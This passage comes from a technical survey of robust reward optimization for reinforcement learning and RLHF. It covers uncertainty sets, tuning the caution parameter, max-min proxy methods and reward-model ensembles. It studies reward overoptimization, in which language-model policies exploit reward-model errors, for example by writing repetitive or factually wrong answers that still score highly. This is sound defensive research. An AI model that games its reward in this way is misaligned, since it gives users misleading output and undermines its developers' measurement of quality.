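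The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. An adversary with a Wasserstein budget can change the reward functions themselves, for example by making lava slightly worse than it is under any hypothesis. If the distance between reward functions is Euclidean and the functions are otherwise unrestricted, a policy's worst case is its mean value minus the penalty that Gadot and colleagues found for a single budget, with the Wasserstein radius as the budget. This penalty doesn't depend on how much the hypotheses disagree, so a φ-divergence is the better choice for a designer who wants caution where they disagree.

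The radius is usually chosen for coverage, so that the set contains the truth with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. *From Data to Uncertainty Sets* (2025) applies this to sets built around a machine-learning model's predictions and derives a bound under which a better model needs a smaller radius for the same chance of failure. It then improves the bound by calculating the chance of failure directly, instead of the chance that the truth lies outside the set. These two probabilities can be very different. When each of the 100 errors above is +1 or −1, every quantity misses its estimate by the full amount, so the truth is never inside the set with Γ = 30, yet the plan succeeds at least 98.9% of the time.

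Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, object to choosing the set's size by a fixed confidence level, because the level ignores the objective and so has no particular connection to good performance. They also object to another common method, cross-validation, which tries several radii and keeps the one with the best average result on held-out data. The average ignores the reduction in variability that is the main benefit of caution.

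A designer can also start from a target and choose the most cautious setting that still meets it in the worst case. If she wants a soft minimum of at least 4.5 in the running example, she can lower τ to about 3.6, where only policy C of the three still reaches the target.

### Why a little caution is cheap

Gotoh and colleagues study an adversary who pays 1/δ times a φ-divergence for changing the observed distribution. At δ = 0 there is no caution, and for the KL divergence δ is 1/τ. For small δ, the planner's objective is approximately

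mean − δ/(2φ″(1)) × variance,

so the variance penalty approximates a whole family of cautious rules and not just the soft minimum.

Their main result concerns how the chosen plan does on new data. As δ rises from zero, the variance of the reward falls in proportion to δ, while the mean falls only in proportion to δ², apart from a small-sample effect that vanishes as the data grow. The reason is that the mean is flat at its peak, so a small step away from the best plan costs almost nothing. Suppose a plan of size x has a mean reward of 10 − (x − 4)² and a variance of x²:

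| Size | Mean | Variance | Loss of mean | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 16 | – | – |
| 3.8 | 9.96 | 14.4 | 0.4% | 10% |
| 3.6 | 9.84 | 13.0 | 1.6% | 19% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% | 75% |

Doubling the first step nearly doubles the reduction in variance but quadruples the loss of mean.

Real data followed the same pattern. Gotoh and colleagues built portfolios of 10 assets from only 50 months of returns. They estimated that δ = 3 would cut the variance by 42% and lower expected utility by 0.07%. Every positive δ lowered the mean a little, so tuning for the mean alone would have selected δ = 0, with no reduction in variance. The usual confidence levels led to portfolios at the very cautious end of the range. In a second test, which classified 569 breast tumors, δ = 0.2 raised the mean score by 1.1% and cut its variance by a third. Such gains in the mean come from the small-sample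 effect and are not guaranteed.

Because nobody knows the true distribution, they trace the trade-off by bootstrapping:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original data, with replacement.
2. Find the best plan for this dataset at each value of δ.
3. Compute the mean and variance of each plan's reward on the original data.
4. Repeat many times and combine the results for each δ.

For reward hypotheses, this would mean resampling the human comparisons and refitting the distribution over rewards each time. That is practical with a Bayesian last layer but takes a lot of compute if every round trains several large reward models.

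The result assumes that the reward is smooth and strictly concave in the decision. A policy's expected return is linear in its visit counts, so the best policy is usually at a corner of the feasible set, where the mean return isn't flat. In the running example, an agent that follows A but switches to C a tenth of the time loses 0.1 of mean value and gains 0.2 under R3, and switching twice as often doubles both. A KL penalty restores the curvature, because the mean reward minus β times the divergence is strictly concave in the answer probabilities. Slight caution should therefore lose little in language-model training, provided the loss is measured on the penalized objective.

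### Improvements that cost nothing in the worst case

Maximin compares policies only by their worst case, so it ranks policy B, worth (4, 4, 4), equal to the earlier policy D, worth (10, 4, 4). Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, point out that standard robust optimization can return a solution like B, leading to poor performance in practice. They call a maximin solution Pareto robustly optimal if no other solution does better in some case and at least as well in all the rest.

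For a finite set of reward hypotheses, a second linear program finds such a policy. The first program computes the best worst-case value v. The second maximizes the mean Σ pᵢVᵢ(π), with every pᵢ positive, while requiring Vᵢ(π) ≥ v under every hypothesis. A policy that was better than the solution under one hypothesis and worse under none would also meet this requirement and have a higher mean, so the solution would not be a maximum.

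The extra step is about as hard to solve as the original problem. Iancu and Trichakis tested their approach on portfolios, inventories and project schedules, and found a significant potential gain. For learned rewards, the improvement has no downside only if the true reward function is in the set. D's extra 6 points under R1 might come from an error in R1, and the behavior that earns them could be harmful under a true reward function outside the set.

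### When the set is too wide or too narrow

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a target, but the only route crosses four cells of unfamiliar ground. The designer believes crossing each cell subtracts between 0 and k points. Staying put earns 0. In the worst case, the trip earns 10 − 4k points.

With k = 3, a maximin robot stays put because the trip could be worth −2 points. If each cell actually deducts 1 point, the robot has given up 6 points. With k = 0.5, the robot sets out with a guarantee of at least 8 points. If each cell actually deducts 5 points, the guarantee fails because the set excludes the true reward function, and the robot ends up with −10.

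Any k above 2.5 produces the same decision to stay put. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) proves that, similarly, raising Γ past a certain threshold no longer changes the best solution in some planning problems. If a designer measures policies against a baseline, staying put means copying the baseline, as Fisch and colleagues warned.

### All rewards correlated with a proxy

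The max-min method of Liu and colleagues plans for the worst reward function among those with a given correlation r to a proxy, so r alone controls the width of the set. The designer supplies the proxy and a reference policy that behaves tolerably. The proxy and all the candidate reward functions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. As r approaches 1, the candidates have to agree with the proxy on those states and actions, but when r is near 0, the proxy barely constrains them.

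The set is infinite, but a formula gives the worst case for any policy that stays where the reference policy goes. Liu and colleagues derive it with Lagrange multipliers, and there is also a short geometric route:

1. Let L(s, a) be the new policy's share of visits to a state and action divided by the reference policy's share. The new policy's average reward under R is then the average of L × R over the reference policy's visits.
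2. Write the proxy as P. Every R in the set equals rP + √(1 − r²)·W, where W has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with P.
3. The first part contributes r·E_π[P], where E_π[P] is the new policy's average proxy reward.
4. The adversary chooses W to penalize whatever the new policy does more often than the reference, except for changes that the proxy itself explains.

The result is

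worst case = r·E_π[P] − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − E_π[P]² ),

where χ² is the average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's visits.

Suppose a reference model gives four answers equally often, and their proxy scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A policy that always gives the first answer has E_π[P] = 1 and χ² = 3. Its worst case is 0.28 at r = 0.9 and −0.72 at r = 0.5. A policy that splits evenly between the first two answers also has E_π[P] = 1, but its χ² is only 1, so the penalty is zero and the worst case equals r. Under the formula, a policy can follow the proxy but is penalized for favoring one answer over another with the same proxy score.

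Occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), an earlier method by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward, so it would penalize both policies for moving away from the reference.

If the true reward is in the set, the new policy improves on the reference policy by at least the worst-case value, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. This holds only for policies that avoid places the reference policy never visits.

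Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments where the proxy is known to mislead:

- **Traffic:** Self-driving cars merge onto a highway. The proxy rewards speed instead of short commutes.
- **Pandemic:** An agent sets lockdown levels. The proxy leaves out the political cost.
- **Glucose:** An agent gives insulin to a simulated patient. The proxy counts the patient's expenses, and the true reward measures health risk.
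- **Tomato:** An agent waters plants in a grid. The proxy gives a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- **Language model:** A reward model with 70 million parameters serves as the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the truth.

Higher is better in every column below. The worst-case columns use the normalized scale and leave out places the reference policy never visits.

| Environment | r | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
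|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min improved the true reward over the reference policy in all five environments, while ORPO made it worse in Pandemic. ORPO had the higher true reward in Traffic, Tomato and the language model. Max-min had the better worst case in every environment, by very large factors in Traffic and Pandemic. ORPO's worst case was weaker partly because of poor estimates of L, which both methods get from a neural network called a discriminator everywhere except in Tomato and the language model. When Liu and colleagues trained ORPO's discriminator for longer, its worst case improved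 in every environment they retried, and in Tomato it rose to −1.1, better than max-min's. The longer training raised the total time for Glucose from about 7 hours to 37.

A more basic problem is that all five max-min policies score below the reference policy on worst-case reward, the measure they were trained to maximize. Every reward function in the set has mean 0 under the reference policy, so the reference policy's worst case is 0, while the max-min policies' worst cases are all negative. A negative lower limit doesn't guarantee any improvement, so the theory doesn't explain the real gains in true reward.

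Training evidently stopped well short of the best policy. In Traffic, the policy trained at r = 0.9 had a worst case of −9,330 when tested at r = 0.9, while the policy trained at r = 0.3 scored −22 on the same test. Errors in estimating L are a likely cause, because the formula squares L, which magnifies them.

### A narrower set with known features

To avoid excessive caution, Liu and colleagues also tried a smaller set containing only weighted sums of known features, with nonnegative weights. In Traffic, the features are speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles. The table shows worst cases over these linear rewards, first with the proxy's features and then with the true reward's features, some of which were absent from training.

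| | ORPO | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, proxy's features | −0.69 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, true features | −0.83 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic, proxy's features | −2.41 | −1.11 | 0.65 |
| Pandemic, true features | −2.65 | −1.11 | −0.17 |

The linear method is the only one with positive values, which mean its policy beats the reference under every reward function in the smaller set. It also achieved higher true rewards than general max-min, with −675 in Traffic and −9.9 in Pandemic. But the guarantee depended on the list of features, and both values turned negative once the test included features the designer had left out. Over the general set of correlated rewards, the linear policies had worst cases of −11,900 and −682,000.

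Designers can also use the worst-case weights to find what a proxy leaves out. With the true features in Pandemic, the adversary gave a weight of 0.95 against the ORPO policy to political cost, which the proxy had omitted.

### What the sweep over r looked like

Liu and colleagues trained general max-min policies at nine values of r in four of the environments. These are the true rewards at five of those values:

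| Environment | Reference | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −1,428 | −750 | −1,034 | −1,399 | −1,337 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −18.48 | −19.27 | −13.75 | −11.01 | −11.05 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −169.3 | −118.3 | −125.1 | −51.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 0.13 | 7.68 | 7.38 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

In Traffic, the policy beat the reference only at r = 0.3 and r = 0.4, and no value of r produced a policy that beat the reference in all four environments. Based on the results in Traffic and Tomato, Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate r when nothing else is known. Following that advice with r = 0.4 would have produced a policy worse than the reference in Pandemic and Glucose.

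They attribute the poor results at low r to excessive caution, but these look more like another training failure. An overly cautious policy should copy the reference policy, which scores −1,004 in Traffic, whereas the policy trained at low r scores −1,428. A small r also gives the badly estimated penalty the most weight.

To select r without looking at the true reward, they chose the value whose policy had the highest worst-case reward. This worked well in Pandemic. In Glucose it selected 0.9, which had a true reward of −48,200, over 0.8, which had −33,300. In Tomato they used 0.4, although 0.2 had a better worst case on the states the reference policy visits. The worst cases are also not directly comparable, because each policy is evaluated against the set it was trained on, and those sets differ in width.

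If a designer can get true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's actions, she can estimate r directly. With 100 independent labels and a sample correlation of 0.5, the standard 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.63. With 1,000 labels it narrows to between 0.45 and 0.55. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end of the interval for a more cautious policy. They also propose minimizing the largest regret over all plausible values of r, but they don't test this.

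### Choosing the caution parameter

The same procedure works for τ, λ, a budget Γ, a CVaR fraction or r:

1. Give the reward hypotheses a common zero and unit, and set some of them aside for testing.
2. Train a policy at each of several settings, from no caution up to the point where more caution no longer changes the policy. Use several random seeds.
3. Evaluate all the policies on the same test hypotheses, and include the reference policy. Record each policy's mean value and its worst case, or its average over the worst 5% if there are enough hypotheses.
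4. Plot the mean against the worst case and remove any policy that another beats on both. If a cautious setting does worse than the reference policy on both, suspect the training before blaming the caution.
5. Start from the policy with the highest mean and move toward more caution while each step gains a lot in the worst case for a small loss of mean. Stop at the bend, where the price rises sharply.
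6. Break any ties in the worst case by choosing the policy with the higher mean.

Gotoh and colleagues used this kind of plot for their portfolios, with variance instead of the worst case. Variance fell quickly up to δ = 5 and slowly after that, so they recommend a δ between 2 and 5.

Some curves have no clear bend, and stretching one axis can make a bend appear or disappear. It is safer to calculate how much mean value is lost at each step per point gained in the worst case. In the running example, moving from A to C lowers the mean by 1 point and raises the worst case by 2, a loss of 0.5 per point gained. Moving from C to B lowers the mean by 1.33 for another 2 points, or 0.67 per point. A designer willing to give up at most 0.6 per point would choose C. One guarding against the loss of the robot would probably give up more and choose B.

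## Ensembles against overoptimization: tests with simulated human preferences

Researchers test cautious rules on language models by training policies with them and evaluating the policies' answers, usually with a gold reward model that stands in for human preferences. Coste and colleagues ran the first such study of ensembles in 2023, using models that are very small by today's standards. Most later researchers have tried to get the same protection against overoptimization with less computation or less caution.

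### The 2023 experiment

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. The gold model had 7 billion and came from an earlier project that trained it on human preferences. The experiment went as follows:

1. Fine-tune the policy and the future reward models on 10,000 example answers.
2. Let the policy write two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and label the pairs with the gold model.
3. Either keep all the labels or reverse 25% of them at random, because human annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time.
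4. Train five reward models on all the comparisons. They share the same data and settings and differ only in their random seed, which sets the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data.
5. Optimize the policy against one reward model, or against all five combined by the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty, and track the gold score.

For the last step, Coste and colleagues used either best-of-n, with n up to 12,500, or 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that changes the policy a little at a time. The reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters and scored the preferred answer higher in 60% to 75% of held-out comparisons.

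Choosing the best of the five models in advance would not have worked. In one set, the model with the highest loss on held-out comparisons didn't overoptimize, while others did.

### Results for best-of-n

The gold score never started to fall with the minimum or the variance penalty, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the mean, it did fall when labels were wrong. All three rules still ended with a higher gold score than the average single reward model. The gain was up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with a quarter of them wrong (70% in the abstract).

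The gold model's zero point is arbitrary, and these percentages depend on it. If a single model leads to a gold score of 0.4 and an ensemble to 0.7, the gain is 75%, but adding 1 to every gold score would make it 21%. Win rates don't depend on the zero point. The next table shows how often the ensemble's final answer had a higher gold score than a single model's answer to the same prompt, with 25% of labels reversed. A rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

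| Reward model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, averaging accounts for most of the improvement, and caution adds only 1.5 to 3.6 points. In PPO, averaging the small models yields almost no improvement, and the variance penalty adds 7 or 8 points. The PPO figures vary by about 3.5 points depending on which single model is used for comparison.

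A likely reason is that PPO moves the policy much further from the starting model. Best-of-n can only return answers that the starting model writes, and even at n = 12,500 the KL divergence is only 8.4. Many PPO runs went far beyond that, some past 150, although Coste and colleagues estimated the divergence differently for PPO.

### Results for reinforcement learning

Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization in PPO but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without notably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimization required a KL penalty of 0.2, and the final gold score was much lower.

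Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, give a reason why the KL penalty is weak on its own. The penalty on an answer depends on how much more likely the policy is to write it than the starting model was. Suppose training samples a bad answer that has probability 0.001 under both the current policy and the starting model. The KL penalty is zero, so if the reward model overrates the answer, the policy learns to write it more often. If the reward models in an ensemble disagree about the answer, a penalty for disagreement applies the first time it appears.

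The pattern held when Coste and colleagues reversed 35% of the labels and when they extended training to 10,000 steps with the small KL penalty. It also held across reward model sizes and amounts of training data, so an ensemble adds to the benefit of a larger reward model.

Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well in most cases, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three. Taking the minimum over more members is also more cautious, so for that rule the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better estimates. Most reasonable values of λ, the weight on the variance penalty, worked.

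### What happened to disagreement during training

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five reward models' scores during PPO. With correct labels, the variance started low and almost tripled when the policy maximized the mean, but rose only slightly with the variance penalty. With 25% of labels reversed, it started much higher, then grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean and only about 20% with the variance penalty at λ = 0.1.

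The growth in variance under the mean is consistent with the policy learning to produce answers that one or two ensemble members overrate. The small growth under the variance penalty is weaker evidence for this, since the penalty directly rewards low variance.

### Making low-rank adapters disagree

Five full reward models use a lot of memory, so Zhai and colleagues trained five low-rank adapters on one shared network. Ordinary adapters were too similar to one another. Their disagreement rose sharply early in training, and after that it was almost the same for good answers as for those of an overoptimized policy.

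Zhai and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards diversity. The method stacks the matrix A from each member's adapter, computes the stack's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values, and divides by the overall size of the entries. If two members each have a single row of length 1, the result is 1 when the rows are identical and 1.41 when they are at right angles. Maximizing this number pushes the adapters to respond to different features of an answer.

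With this term, disagreement rose gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point. The adapters made up 1.25% of the network's 7 billion parameters. Together they picked the preferred answer 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.0% for ordinary adapters and 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model.

In a summarization test with a 6-billion-parameter gold model, a policy trained on the mean reward from the diverse adapters still overoptimized. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation across adapters from that mean stopped the overoptimization in results averaged over four seeds. The policy ended with a lower learned reward but a higher gold score than the one trained on the mean alone. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty may also discourage good answers that are slightly unfamiliar.

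### Optimizing against a confidence region

Researchers at ByteDance and several universities dropped the ensemble altogether. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, keep one reward model and treat only its output layer as uncertain. As before, z is the vector that the network computes for an answer, and θ̂ is the trained output layer. The method, AdvPO, considers every output layer θ in an ellipsoid around θ̂:

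(θ − θ̂)ᵀ M (θ − θ̂) ≤ b², where M = λI + Σ z zᵀ.

The sum runs over all the answers in the training comparisons, so the ellipsoid is narrow in directions those answers cover well. The constant b sets the ellipsoid's overall size.

An adversary then picks one θ for the whole policy. Let g be the average z of the policy's answers minus the average z of some reference answers, such as good answers written by people. The worst case is

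θ̂·g − b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g).

This rule penalizes the policy as a whole, so it is less cautious than penalizing each answer separately. If M is the identity matrix, b = 1 and the reference is zero, two answers with vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) would each receive a penalty of 2.24. A policy that produces both equally often has g = (1, 0) and a penalty of only 1, because no single θ can lower both answers' rewards through the second coordinate.

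M can overstate how well the comparisons measure a weight, because it adds up the answers themselves. The matrix H of the Bayesian last layer avoids this because it is built from the differences between the two answers in each comparison. If both answers in every comparison were equally polite, the comparisons would give no information about how much politeness is worth, but its weight would still appear well measured under M. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a similar penalty from the spread of the starting model's answers rather than from the comparisons.

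To test the uncertainty estimate, Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model. They sampled answers every 10 steps of PPO and checked whether the estimate grew with the gap between learned reward and gold score. The estimate tracked the gap about as well as disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter reward models did. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked it much less closely, and on summaries that disagreement fell as the gap grew. An earlier version of the paper, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), reports that using five of the smaller models didn't help.

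AdvPO also kept the gold score from falling. For a final comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on real human preferences, and GPT-4 and human labelers judged the policies' answers. The table gives the percentages of comparisons AdvPO won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Opponent | Dialogue, wins–losses | Summaries, wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31–20 | 75–18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5–25 | 55–39 |
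| Three 7-billion-parameter models, penalty per answer | 29.3–21.9 | 60–33 |
| Five low-rank adapters, penalty per answer | 65.5–19 | 84–16 |

On summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 once PPO also gets the reference answers, so much of the advantage comes from those answers. The three-model ensemble didn't have them either, which makes its loss to AdvPO less informative. The adapters lost by more than plain PPO did, which suggests that they made the policy worse. Zhang and colleagues tried two versions of the adapter method and reported the better one, but they were implementing a method that competes with their own.

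### Blending a nominal reward with the worst case

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Baichuan, maximize

λ × nominal value + (1 − λ) × worst value.

This objective resembles BROIL's, but it replaces the mean with a single trusted reward and CVaR with the minimum. Five output heads share one network, and each head trains on a different fifth of the data. Each head produces a mean score and a standard deviation for every answer. The trusted, or nominal, reward is the mean score from the head with the smallest standard deviation.

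The heads also need a common scale. Yan and colleagues first train an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. They then subtract one half from its predicted win probability, multiply the result by a constant, and train each head to match that value. The targets for all the heads therefore lie in the same bounded range, centered on zero.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for 800 steps at each of six values of λ and tested it on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. These are the average improvements over the starting model, in percent:

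| | λ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 200 steps | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| After 800 steps | 2.40 | 2.41 | 2.61 | 2.22 | 1.49 | 0.19 |

At λ = 1 the method reduces to standard training on the nominal reward. The main result is that after 800 steps, accuracy was about 1.1 percentage points higher at λ = 0.4 than at λ = 1, a relative gain of 2.42%. Nearly a third of this gain comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where accuracy was 36.2% at λ = 0.4 and 31.5% at λ = 1.

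The table is stronger evidence for using the minimum than for blending. After 800 steps, the pure minimum (λ = 0) was only 0.21 below the best blend, a gap small enough to be noise. The blend had a clearer lead after 200 steps, so blending may only speed up learning. In a separate comparison, training on the lowest of the five scores beat training on the highest in 12 of 16 benchmarks and lost in three.

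Yan and colleagues also tried replacing the reward with random numbers, to imitate a reward model whose scores are unrelated to the answers. Training on one random score per answer damaged the policy most, a constant reward damaged it least, and the minimum of five random scores fell in between. The minimum of five independent normal scores has a standard deviation about a third smaller than that of one score, so it changes the policy less.

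Shrinking every reward by a third has the same effect as raising the KL coefficient by half. Some of the stability gained by taking the minimum could therefore come from a weaker reward signal rather than from detecting errors. In the 2023 experiment, a single model with a stronger KL penalty did not match the ensembles, which suggests that the weaker signal isn't the whole explanation.

### Pessimism without a reward model

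Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, but it also overoptimizes. When Barla and colleagues trained language models with DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss didn't select the best version.

Their method, PEPO, trains several policies on separate parts of the data and takes the minimum of the rewards they imply. The resulting policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any member gives it, after a correction for each prompt. Ignoring that correction, suppose two members assign these probabilities to three answers:

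| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rescaled | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Real text has too many possible answers for anyone to compute the rescaled row, but a program can still sample from it. The program draws an answer from member 1 and keeps it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by member 1's probability. Otherwise it draws again. It keeps answer 1 one time in six and always keeps the other two. The minimums add up to 0.5, so the program needs two draws on average, and more when the members disagree more. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" after too many failed draws.

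For their large tests they used a faster approximation that takes the minimum one token at a time. AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges pairs of answers, gave these win rates against the starting model, with each method at its best point in training:

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
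| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The two rival methods are also designed to prevent overoptimization, but their guarantees require knowing which model wrote the answers in the dataset. Here, a mixture of models including GPT-4 wrote them. With three ensemble members for Llama and two for Mistral, PEPO's win rate leveled off during training instead of dropping. Adding more members for Mistral made the results worse because each one then learned from less data.

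The theory behind PEPO doesn't cover ensembles this small. It assumes a finite list of prompts and answers, and requires at least 3.5 × log(number of prompts × number of answers² / δ) members for a failure probability of δ. Even with 10 prompts, 10 answers and δ = 5%, the minimum is 35 members.

### What the ensembles cost

The methods place their costs at different stages:

| Method | What it trains | Cost when in use |
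|---|---|---|
| Five separate reward models | Five full networks | Five passes to score each answer |
| Five low-rank adapters | About 1% of one large network | Five passes to score each answer |
| Five output heads | One network, in two stages | One pass to score each answer |
| AdvPO | One reward model | One pass and a small matrix product |
| PEPO with k members | k adapters, each on 1/k of the data | k passes for every token the policy writes |

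Fine-tuning five reward models takes little compute compared with pretraining one larger model, but holding all five in memory during reinforcement learning is harder. At 1.3 billion parameters each, they take up more than four times as much memory as the policy in the 2023 experiment.

Sharing the network removes most of this burden. Yan and colleagues used 24 graphics processors: 10 for the policy, 10 for the critic (a network that predicts future reward), 2 for the reference model and 2 for the five-headed reward model. Five separate reward models, at 2 processors each, would have needed 10.

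When memory is limited, one large reward model may be better than several small ones. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a per-answer penalty based on the last layer of one 7-billion-parameter model beat a penalty based on three 3-billion-parameter models, winning 64% to 26% on summaries and 39.5% to 31% in dialogue.

Training PEPO takes no more compute than training ordinary DPO, since each comparison goes to only one member of the ensemble, but generating each answer takes more. PEPO also doesn't produce a single network that a developer could train further, so Barla and colleagues recommend it only as the last stage of training.

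Testing can take more computing time than training. In the 2023 experiment, generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

### What a gold model can and cannot show

The gold model supplies the labels, so the reward models' errors have known sources: too little data, too small a network, reversed labels, or answers unlike those in the comparisons. An ensemble that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work with real annotators.

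Passing is weaker evidence, because the gold model is also a neural network trained on comparisons. If it rewards long or confident answers as much as the other reward models do, a policy that exploits this will appear to improve. One of the 2023 prompts was a question about the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained with PPO against a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum and with the variance penalty repeated themselves less, but one gave the distance as 43 miles and the other placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is roughly 14 miles south of Seattle, but an answer could get a high gold score without getting this right.

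Random label reversals also imitate human disagreement poorly. In a study by Yan and colleagues, trained experts and outside annotators judged the same 209 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. The two groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and picked opposite answers on only 4.5%. In most of their disagreements, one group saw a tie. Reversing a quarter of all labels at random reverses clear cases, which people rarely get wrong, and leaves out mistakes that many annotators make in the same direction.

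In some tests the gold model isn't independent of the reward models. For their question-answering test, Zhai and colleagues checked 7-billion-parameter reward models against a 3-billion-parameter gold model. They chose this gold model because it was trained on more data, but that data included the dataset used to train the reward models.

Afrin and Shihab work out how errors in the gold model distort the results. Researchers measure a reward model's error as its score minus the gold score. Suppose the reward models share an error with variance 1, and the gold model has independent errors with variance 0.5. The shared error then appears to have variance 1.5, while the disagreement between the reward models stays the same. By the same arithmetic, if the gold model makes exactly the same shared error, the measured variance is zero and the shared error goes undetected.

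The result can depend on the choice of gold model. Afrin and Shihab compared two models from different families that could each have served as the gold standard. The rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Switching from one model to the other would often have reversed judgments on the open-ended prompts.

Problems with checkable answers don't need a gold model. In 2026, Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems and used five automated judges to choose one. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the problems. Selecting by the minimum score or with the variance penalty gave a correct answer for 13 problems in each case, compared with 12 for the mean and 9 for the best single judge. These differences are too small to rank the rules. The five judges together did better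 than the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

The lack of a difference between the rules fits the 2023 win rates, where cautious rules did little better than averaging in best-of-n. Choosing among 32 answers gives a KL divergence of only 2.5, which may be too little optimization for averaging to fail.

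## Errors that all the reward models share, and how to test for them

An ensemble can protect a policy from an error only if some members don't make it. When all the reward models overrate the same answers, the mean and minimum of their scores are also too high, and a variance penalty doesn't help because the models agree.

### An experiment with human preferences

In 2023 Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested ensembles on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them. The reward models learned from human comparisons for the first two tasks, and from examples labeled for whether one text follows from another for the third.

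The researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for every task and size.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The 3-billion-parameter models picked the preferred summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across the 25. In dialogue, they averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

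The models stopped agreeing once one of them had selected the answers. In this test, a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, and other reward models of the same size scored its choices:

| Who scores the summary | Score of a random summary | Score of the chosen summary |
|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 |
| Models from the same pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.63 |
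| Models from other pretraining runs | 0.67 | 2.35 |

When one reward model was used to select outputs, reward models from other pretraining runs gave those outputs only about three quarters of the score improvement that the selecting model gave. The gap was no smaller for large models than for small ones. Two models from different pretraining runs gave the same summary out of 64 the highest score only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two from the same run. Reinforcement learning also reduced agreement between models, especially with a weak KL penalty.

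These results support Gleave and Irving's suspicion that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model are too similar.

### What the ensembles gained

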